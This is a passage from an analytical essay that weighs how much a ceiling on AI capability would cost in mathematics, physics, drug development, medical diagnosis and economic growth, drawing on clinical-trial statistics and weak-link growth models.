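The research ceiling would also have allowed the mathematics, unless AI had automated the research used to develop the models. It might have barred the work on matrix multiplication if the purpose was to build faster neural networks. OpenAI hasn't put a number on the first threshold of its rising ceiling, so it's unclear whether its own model would have been legal.

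Supporters of the tool ceiling could answer that mathematics doesn't require a general system. A model that only proved theorems would lack one of the three forbidden properties, even if it surpassed every mathematician. This is a good answer, but all the results described here came from general-purpose models. Nobody knows whether a narrow system could match them, or how many years later it would do so.

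### Physics, where data is scarce

Particle physics is Amodei's main example of a science that needs data. Its physicists are already ingenious and have many theories, but they have too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they could speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has proposed a circular accelerator about 91 kilometers around, but it would not start colliding particles before the 2040s.

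In 2026, Claude completed an extremely long calculation in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. A physicist wrote on Planet Musings, a collection of physics blogs, that the result surprised experts but was in a sense a mathematics problem, and that they knew of no fundamental insight into physics that followed from it. The lack of new insight is what one would expect if data limits progress in particle physics.

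### Biology and materials, where experiments take time

AlphaFold, which falls under every ceiling, shows how much a narrow tool can do in an experimental science. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold predicts it in minutes. Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structures scientists already had (summarized in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026, *Bridging Distant Ideas*).

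But AlphaFold's makers could train it on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had been filling since 1971, and could check each prediction against a right answer. Few scientific questions have fifty years of clean data, and AI tools may draw scientists toward the ones that do. Hao and others, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, examined papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. The difference in output probably overstates AI's effect, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools.

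Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, invents the methods and directs the experiments, not a tool that only analyzes biologists' data. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and he thinks researchers could make them at least ten times faster. His forecasts for medicine rest on this claim. He gives three reasons for it. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. Many discoveries could have come years earlier: biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for general gene editing. And the successful projects were often small and poorly funded.

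This is evidence that good scientists are scarce, but it doesn't show that superhuman ones are needed. Amodei writes that discoveries would speed up with many more "talented, creative researchers". The human-level ceiling would allow any number of them, so it would undermine his forecast only if biology needs ideas that no person could have. The tool ceiling would undermine it directly, because a virtual biologist has to be general and independent.

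Self-driving laboratories offer the most direct evidence on how far AI can speed up experiments. In these laboratories, robots run the experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. The best known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which mixes and heats powders to try to make new solid materials. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined the results and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had misread X-ray measurements and that about two thirds of its successes were probably variants of known materials.

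A general-purpose model has since done better on a simpler task. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks and asked it to find cheaper ways of making a protein without living cells. Over six rounds, the model tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40 percent. GPT-5 was well short of superintelligence, and a person could have approved each round, so the work could have been done even under the tool ceiling. Robots ran thousands of tests side by side, but each round had to finish before the model could learn from it. A smarter model might have needed fewer rounds, but it could not have made the reactions run faster.

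### What is a theorem worth?

The 2026 results in mathematics are among the largest scientific achievements in decades, but almost none of them has a practical use yet. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October release, but he argues that progress in mathematics eventually advances science and technology too.

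The Fourier transform shows how small the immediate gains are. For a million measurements, log n is about 20, so the October method would save about three parts in ten trillion. The November result is much larger in theory, but Maier calculates that at the same size it could cut the work by at most a factor of four or five, even with a perfect program. The theory also ignores the time computers spend moving data, which takes up most of the running time in practice. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, describes most of AI's new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they would help only on problems far larger than any people will ever solve.

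The famous theorems have a similar problem. Real fluids never reach infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes result gives aircraft designers no reason to change their calculations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the run cost "millions of dollars", more than the $1 million prize for solving the problem, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim. Most mathematicians already assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true. Its proof makes certain many results that had depended on the hypothesis, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't provide a way to break the encryption that protects websites.

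Some theorems become valuable, but it can take a very long time. Leonhard Euler published the result behind RSA encryption in 1763, and RSA appeared in 1977. A delay that long makes a theorem's economic value today small. If a discovery will be worth $1 billion in fifty years and investors could earn 3 percent a year elsewhere, it is worth about $230 million now. Postponing it by another decade would cut that value by about a quarter. AI could shorten the wait by finding uses for new ideas as well as the ideas themselves, in which case a ceiling on AI's abilities would mean losing more value.

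Theorems have also become cheap to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost of each October result at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. One useful algorithm could repay that, but a harmful one could cost far more, since some of the new work concerns attacks on encryption and companies would have to replace any system it broke.

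Scientific value includes understanding, which has advanced more slowly than the count of theorems suggests. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). He expects others to simplify it greatly. Experts have done this with an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). A ceiling on AI capability would give people time to understand the proofs they have, but they would wait longer for new ones.

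The gap between scientific and economic value is therefore clearest where AI is strongest. The sciences with the largest markets, such as those behind drugs, batteries and chips, depend on experiments. The value of superhuman reasoning in those sciences depends partly on whether skill at proofs carries over to messier work, which Williams regards as an open question. If it does, AI could correct mistakes like the A-Lab's misread X-rays, but the lab would still have to heat its powders for hours.

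## Does curing disease depend on superintelligence?

Medicine is the hardest case for supporters of a ceiling on AI capability. Amodei expects powerful AI to defeat most diseases within about a decade of its arrival. How much a ceiling would delay cures depends on which steps in drug development take the most time and whether a smarter AI could shorten them.

### How companies make a drug

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. Finding a good target can take decades of basic research, though nobody has a reliable average for how long it takes. Chemists then search for molecules that act on the target and modify the best ones until one is strong enough, reaches the right organ and does no obvious harm to cells. After testing the drug's safety in animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to try it in people.

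Phase 1 trials test a drug in 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 trials test it in up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo in 300 to 3,000 patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes these sizes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator.

The averages in the table's first two rows come from industry benchmarks that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, the most widely used figures for the early stages. The rest come from a 2021 study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, and cover trials from 2011 to 2020.

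| Stage | Average time | Share of projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The whole process takes 16 years, two thirds of it after the first person takes the drug. Multiplying the last four pass rates gives a candidate entering Phase 1 a 7.9 percent chance of approval. The FDA's rules of thumb differ by phase but give a similar result, with about 6 percent of candidates getting through all three phases.

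Clinical trials have not become faster over the past decade. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells data about them, puts the median time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that this matches the slowest point of the past decade. Companies took longer to recruit patients and left longer gaps between trials. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2.6 billion for a new drug.

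### Amodei's forecast

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He says this progress might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list.

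The forecast rests on his view that more talent would bring more discoveries like CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them are independent, so a large population of AI biologists could pursue hundreds at once. He limits his forecast to a tenfold speed-up because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new instruments take several attempts to get right.

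The cancer item on the list doesn't follow from the forecast. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and concludes that most cancer would disappear this century anyway. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. His 95 percent figure therefore depends on discoveries becoming more powerful as well as more frequent.

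A discovery also has to become an approved treatment, and a process that takes ten years in people doesn't fit into a forecast of five to ten. Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a simple trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei points out that COVID vaccines took nine months to approve and thinks two would have been enough. He expects about a year from start to finish for drugs that work very well, and hopes that AI will also build better cell and animal models, so that fewer drugs fail in people.

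A strong effect doesn't shorten every part of a drug trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, doctors can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. With 25 patients, they can only rule out side effects that affect more than about one in eight. Many diseases also develop slowly. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers must give it to healthy people and then wait years to see who becomes ill.

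Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing it took most of the year. Even that was unusually fast, because governments paid for factories in advance and the virus was spreading so quickly that differences between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within months. The vaccine was first authorized in the United States only for emergency use.

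### How AI-designed drugs have done

Existing AI has sped up the early stages of drug development. The best evidence on the later stages is a 2024 Boston Consulting Group study, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which followed drugs from companies built around AI. In Phase 1, 80 to 90 percent succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, about 40 percent did, which is comparable to the past average, according to the study.

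The Phase 2 figure comes from only ten trials, four of them successful, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the same 40 percent with a current industry average of 29 percent and treats it as an improvement. Ten trials are too few to show which reading is right.

Roland reports newer results for small companies. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of their AI-enabled drugs passed Phase 1, a much higher rate than at similar companies that didn't use AI. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. Roland warns that the group was small and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

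Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 also tests the target, and a drug aimed at a protein that doesn't drive the disease will fail however well the molecule is designed. If every drug in the industry passed Phase 1 at a rate of 75 percent and nothing else changed, the overall chance of approval would rise from 7.9 percent to about 11 percent. According to ProMarket, the Boston Consulting Group itself concluded that the effect was positive but modest.

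The most closely watched AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule, and says it got from target to molecule in about 18 months. In a trial that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20 milliliters less. This is promising, but the groups were tiny and the margins of error overlapped.

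In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, which the company calls the first for a drug designed by generative AI. The first volunteer had taken the drug almost five years earlier. The trials have already taken about three times as long as the design, and the longest trial has just begun.

Other AI-designed drugs have failed. Bilodeau describes a Verge Genomics treatment for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs with physics simulations and machine learning, stopped work on a leukemia drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

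The first approval may come in early 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Whether that would count as a success for AI is disputed. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus discovered the drug using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for how much AI a drug's discovery must involve to count as an AI success.

Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, has made the largest bet on better drug design. In February, the company said its design software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. It raised $5 billion in November and reported positive results from preclinical tests, but has not yet tested a drug in people (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Even if its software leads to better drugs, patients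 are unlikely to get one before the mid-2030s unless its trials run much faster than average.

### Which improvement would yield the most drugs?

Published figures can be used to roughly compare three ways AI could help. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. If 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved, a steady 79 approvals a year requires 1,000 candidates to enter Phase 1 annually. Of those, 520 reach Phase 2, about 150 reach Phase 3, and 87 are submitted to a regulator. This example treats the world as one country with average success rates, so only the proportions matter.

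If design became five times faster, finding and refining a molecule would take 11 months instead of 4.5 years, and each new drug would arrive 3.6 years sooner. In the long run there would still be 79 approvals a year, because the same number of candidates would enter trials. The one-time gain would be 3.6 years' worth of drugs, or about 280, arriving early, and that would require enough trial capacity to test the extra candidates when they all appeared at once.

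If ten times as many candidates entered trials and were as good as today's, approvals would rise from 79 to 790 a year, but only if trial capacity also grew tenfold. Even if each drug needed only one Phase 3 trial, that phase would need between 450,000 and 4.5 million patients a year, compared with 45,000 to 450,000 now. The industry ran 5,318 trials in one recent year, according to The Consulting Report's *IQVIA Report Reveals Key Improvements in Biopharma R&D Metrics*, so it would have to run more than 50,000. If trial capacity stayed fixed and companies picked candidates at random, approvals would stay at 79 a year.

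If 58 percent of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 29 percent, approvals would double to 158 a year. The number of drugs in Phases 1 and 2 would stay the same, and the number in Phase 3 would grow from 150 a year to 300.

| Change | Approvals a year | First extra or earlier drugs | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | | 1,000 in Phase 1, 150 in Phase 3 |
| Design five times faster | 79, after a one-time gain of up to 280 | About 12 years | The same, after a temporary surge |
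| Ten times more candidates | 790 at most | About 16 years | Ten times as many |
| Success rate doubled | 158 | About 8 to 16 years | The same, but twice as many in Phase 3 |

Increasing the number of candidates gives the highest total on paper, but doubling the success rate gives the largest gain that today's trial system could come close to handling, and it could also be the quickest. If AI helped doctors identify which patients a drug suits, the change could apply to drugs about to enter Phase 2, which are 8.2 years from approval. If the improvement came from choosing better targets, new drugs would have to start from the beginning, which would take 16 years, or about 12 with faster design. Roland finds that most current AI-enabled drugs use AI to design molecules, and only a small share use it to choose the disease or the patients.

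Amodei's forecast of 50 years' progress in five is the same tenfold increase as the second case. Better drugs could achieve it with fewer approvals, since one cure is worth more than several drugs that each add a few months of life. But if progress is measured by approvals, better design can deliver it only with far more trials, far higher success rates or much faster testing. With 1,000 candidates a year, 79 percent would have to succeed.

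The second and third changes also help each other, because cheap drug candidates become more valuable when researchers can tell which ones deserve a trial. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley, 2016) modeled drug research as a search for rare successful drugs using imperfect tests. It found that raising the correlation between a laboratory test's results and results in patients by just 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times more molecules.

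### Which of these needs superhuman AI?

Faster drug design doesn't depend on superintelligence. Insilico's 18-month timeline and Isomorphic's software came from existing AI, and much of that AI is narrow enough to remain legal even under the tool ceiling, as long as people approve the main steps.

Testing more candidates takes patients and a great deal of skilled work, such as writing trial plans, searching medical records for suitable volunteers, checking data and preparing applications to regulators. AI at the level of a competent professional could do much of this work and shorten the gaps between trials, which IQVIA found were growing. The human-level ceiling would allow this, and so would the tool ceiling if enough people supervised. Trials would still need human patients even with superintelligence, although a smarter system might design trials that need fewer of them.

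Superhuman insight is most likely to help with doubling the success rate, because that depends on understanding what causes a disease. But choosing targets with support from human genetics already does better than that. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Finding such links requires DNA and medical records from very large numbers of people, and statistics that human experts understand well. Most drug projects lack this support, partly because nobody has collected enough data on the disease and partly because genetics doesn't reveal a good target for every illness.

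Whether curing the remaining diseases requires superintelligence depends on where the missing knowledge is. If it is scattered across published papers, as the clues to CRISPR were, better reasoning could find it without new experiments, but a hundred thousand expert-level AIs reading everything might find it too. If the knowledge doesn't exist yet, researchers must first measure something new in patients, and superhuman AI would help mainly by inventing better instruments. Superhuman AI has a decisive advantage only if the clues exist but are too complex for any number of experts to piece together. Alzheimer's might be such a disease, but nobody can show that in advance.

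Most drugs due for approval before the mid-2030s are already in trials or about to enter them. A ceiling on AI capability agreed today would therefore have little effect on new medicines for its first eight to ten years, unless AI above the ceiling could make trials much faster. After that, the loss would grow as drugs that stronger AI might have found were never developed.

### Diagnosis and the care that already exists

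Better diagnosis can help patients without a new drug. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI receives all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask, which examinations and tests to order, and when to change their minds.

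Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with a short summary. A second AI held the full file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the diagnosing AI asked for it. The researchers kept a running total of test costs and also included a set of more typical emergency department cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
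|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, with textbooks and online references for the physicians | 83% | 36% |
| Difficult cases, without references for the physicians | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a cheaper setting still reached 81 percent on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The comparison with physicians favors the AI in one respect, because the physicians worked alone on deliberately baffling cases, for which a generalist would normally consult a specialist. Emergency cases are more representative of ordinary medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes an earlier study with a narrower gap, in which an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67 percent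 of emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

Neither result shows that patients would live longer, since a correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. MAI-DxO is not a superintelligence as the ceilings define it, despite the announcement's title. It surpasses generalists at one task, and an early version ran on o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. A hospital could use it under any of the ceilings if a doctor approved the tests and the treatment.

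The largest gains may come from treatments doctors have had for decades. The World Health Organization estimated in 2023 that about four in five people with high blood pressure don't get adequate treatment, although the drugs are old and cheap. Tuberculosis is usually curable with antibiotics, yet it killed about 1.25 million people that year. Many died because nobody diagnosed them in time, or because they couldn't get or finish the treatment.

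AI can help with part of this problem. Since 2021, the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is useful where radiologists are scarce. The software is narrow and would be legal under every ceiling. A chatbot with the knowledge of a good family doctor could also remind people to take their pills and answer their questions at almost no cost. Clinics would still need X-ray machines, a reliable supply of drugs, and nurses to give them out. A more intelligent AI would not change who pays for those.

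## Do bottlenecks cap what extra intelligence is worth?

A clinic with a brilliant AI diagnostician but no nurses can treat very few people. Many economists think whole economies work in a similar way. Output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the tasks that improve slowly limit the gains from the rest. If these economists are right, even unlimited intelligence would add only a limited amount to output, and a ceiling on AI would do less economic harm than its critics suppose.

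### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, such as many services, tend to grow.

Suppose 100 workers can each make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, and people always want one haircut with every shirt. Fifty workers sew, fifty cut hair, and the economy produces 50 of each an hour. Then a machine makes sewing ten times faster. Now only about 9 people need to sew, the other 91 cut hair, and output rises to about 91 of each, a gain of 82 percent. If shirts took no labor at all, everyone would cut hair and output would reach 100 of each, so faster sewing can at most double output.

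The share of people's spending that goes to haircuts rises from half to 91 percent once the machine arrives, although barbers have become no better at cutting hair. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which things that haven't become cheaper to make take up a growing share of spending.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) of Stanford University notes that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, since someone must still decide what to compute. Computers do not dominate spending either. According to *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP, and households spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers.

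### An economy of weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turned Baumol's observation into a model of automation. A weak link is a task that output depends on and that other tasks can't replace. In simplified form, total output Y combines the output of every task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, each with a weight α:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

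The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output replaces another's, and in the shirt economy it was zero. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it, so total spending on it falls. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

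Aghion and colleagues used this model to ask what a superintelligence would do to the economy. They divided tasks into cognitive and physical ones and imagined an AI that improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks is unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, which they consider hardly controversial, the direct effect on output could be modest. A larger effect would require the AI to keep finding better ways of doing physical work.

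### The value of infinite intelligence

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculated how large the direct effect would be. Suppose that AI takes over tasks that make up a share s of GDP and multiplies their output by m, while everything else stays the same. The formula for total output then becomes

$$\left(\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = s\,m^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s)$$

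When σ is below 1, the exponent on m is negative, so the first term on the right shrinks toward zero as m grows. With infinite productivity it vanishes. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from labor's share of GDP, about two thirds, and suppose AI takes on half of it, so s is one third. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19 percent (they give 18). The gain is 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and 238 percent if σ is 0.75. All of these gains are large in dollar terms, but they are finite and would happen only once.

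The table applies the same equation to two more cases. In one, AI makes cognitive work ten times as abundant instead of infinitely abundant. In the other, the workers AI displaces move to the remaining jobs.

| σ | Infinite software | Ten times as much cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work | Infinite cognitive work, with displaced workers in other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 19% | 48% |
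| 0.5 | 2% | 43% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 80% | 238% | 368% |

If many copies of an expert-level AI can stand in for a smarter mind, they could supply ten times today's cognitive work without exceeding the human-level ceiling. With σ at 0.3, that tenfold increase would provide almost all the gain from infinite intelligence. With σ at 0.5, it would provide 43 of the 50 percentage points of that gain. But with σ at 0.75, it would provide only about a third of the gain, so intelligence beyond the human level would be worth a great deal.

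Jones and Tonetti's figures also assume that displaced workers stay idle, whereas in the shirt economy all of the gain came from sewers who became barbers. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be 48 percent instead of 19 if everyone whose cognitive job disappeared moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there. The actual gain would fall somewhere in between, because displaced workers would need time to retrain, as a software engineer would to become an electrician.

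*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models that move from job to job, with σ set at 0.5. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI, and the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. This growth rate is compatible with weak links, which limit how far output can rise but not how quickly it gets there. Wages follow Baumol's pattern. They end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher in all other jobs, because people in those jobs now do the scarce work. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out advances in robotics.

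GDP may also be the wrong measure. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that technological progress could in principle speed up enormously while GDP growth hardly changed. For example, a cheap cure for a disease that is now expensive to manage would save lives but might lower measured health spending. So a 19 percent gain in GDP doesn't prove that people would benefit by only that much.

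### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti also looked for weak links in the past. They asked how much American productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over a new task. Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Without new automation after 1950, that growth rate would have been lower by at least 1.0 percentage point, or 87 percent.

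Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But under weak links, a machine that keeps improving at the same task makes that task so cheap that further improvement adds little to overall growth. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to fast-improving machines. Machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023.

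The 87 percent is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call heroic. If automation spread only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimate also depends on σ. A value of 0.1 gives a loss of 57 percent, while 0.5 gives 134 percent, which would mean that productivity fell for 73 years. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast if no machine could take a new job.

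Even so, history suggests that AI would add more to the economy by becoming competent at new tasks than by becoming superhuman at tasks it already does. Combine harvesters, welding robots and spreadsheets are narrow tools, so nearly everything behind that 87 percent would have been possible under the tool ceiling. It is harder to say whether narrow tools can also take over the remaining fifth, because those tasks have gone the longest without being automated.

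### Growth that speeds up slowly

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research produces ideas that make further automation worthwhile. In the slow version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

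A result of "infinite" means the equations have broken down and is not a prediction. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones updated the figures and concluded that growth could indeed explode, but slowly. In the updated figures, the fast version reaches 13 percent growth by 2040.

A rough formula shows what drives the difference. The strength of the flywheel, Φ, is approximately

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_L + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

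where g_L is how fast people get better at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g_Y is the economy's growth rate at the start. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. The slow version has (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, which is about 1, and the fast one has (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, which is about 2.

Jones and Tonetti also modeled a case in which people must do 3 percent of tasks forever. Growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve, but in the slow calibration this case is indistinguishable from full automation for about 75 years.

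Some ceilings would deliberately create a permanent weak link. The tool ceiling, for example, requires human oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies this kind of checking as the last weak link, because even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of essential human oversight holds back growth. In the formula, unlimited AI on tasks worth 99 percent of GDP would multiply output by about 7 with σ at 0.3, or by 100 with σ at 0.5. A society that kept human oversight permanently could still become very rich, but it would give up the later acceleration discussed in the next section.

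### Objections to the weak-link model

Many AI researchers expect far faster growth than this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) explains why these researchers find Jones and Tonetti's model unconvincing and suggests several changes to it.

One objection is that the model ignores where inventors direct their effort. It assumes that a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task, but in reality there is more money in fixing bottlenecks. If electricians become the most expensive part of building a house, investors will pay for robots that pull cable or for walls that arrive already wired. This is a good criticism of the equations, but the incentive isn't new. Health care, schooling and construction have been expensive for decades, and anyone who made them much cheaper could have grown rich. Progress in the historical data was slow even though many people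 tried. AI could change this by supplying far more inventors, which would help most where progress depends on new ideas. It would help less where the obstacle is a building code or a patient who wants a human nurse.

The critique also proposes treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, so that scarce human labor is no longer the bottleneck. But the formula for cognitive work already includes an unlimited supply of such workers and still gives a finite gain. Digital workers remove the remaining weak links only if they also have bodies. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, because millions of years of evolution refined walking, handling things and seeing. Their examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping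 an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones's slides give the precedent of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US Defense Department's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

None of those jobs requires superhuman ability. A robot as good as a competent electrician would be within the human-level ceiling, and it would do more for the economy than an AI that outthinks every physicist but can't do physical work. The best argument for the smarter AI is that it might design the robot sooner.

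AI could also make people better at the tasks they keep. An apprentice electrician, for example, might do better work with an AI advising through an earpiece. Jones and Tonetti leave this out by assuming that a machine either does a task or doesn't, so a better computer never makes a person better at that task. If AI did all the cognitive work and also made people 50 percent more productive at everything else, the gain with σ at 0.3 would rise from 19 to 39 percent. Jones and Tonetti could reply that they find almost no improvement in people's own abilities since 1950. They argue that a college graduate today, without a computer, would probably be only slightly better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate of 1950. But this finding partly reflects their accounting, which credits the machine with anything a person achieves by using one. Good assistance does make people more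 productive, and it doesn't require an AI smarter than an expert.

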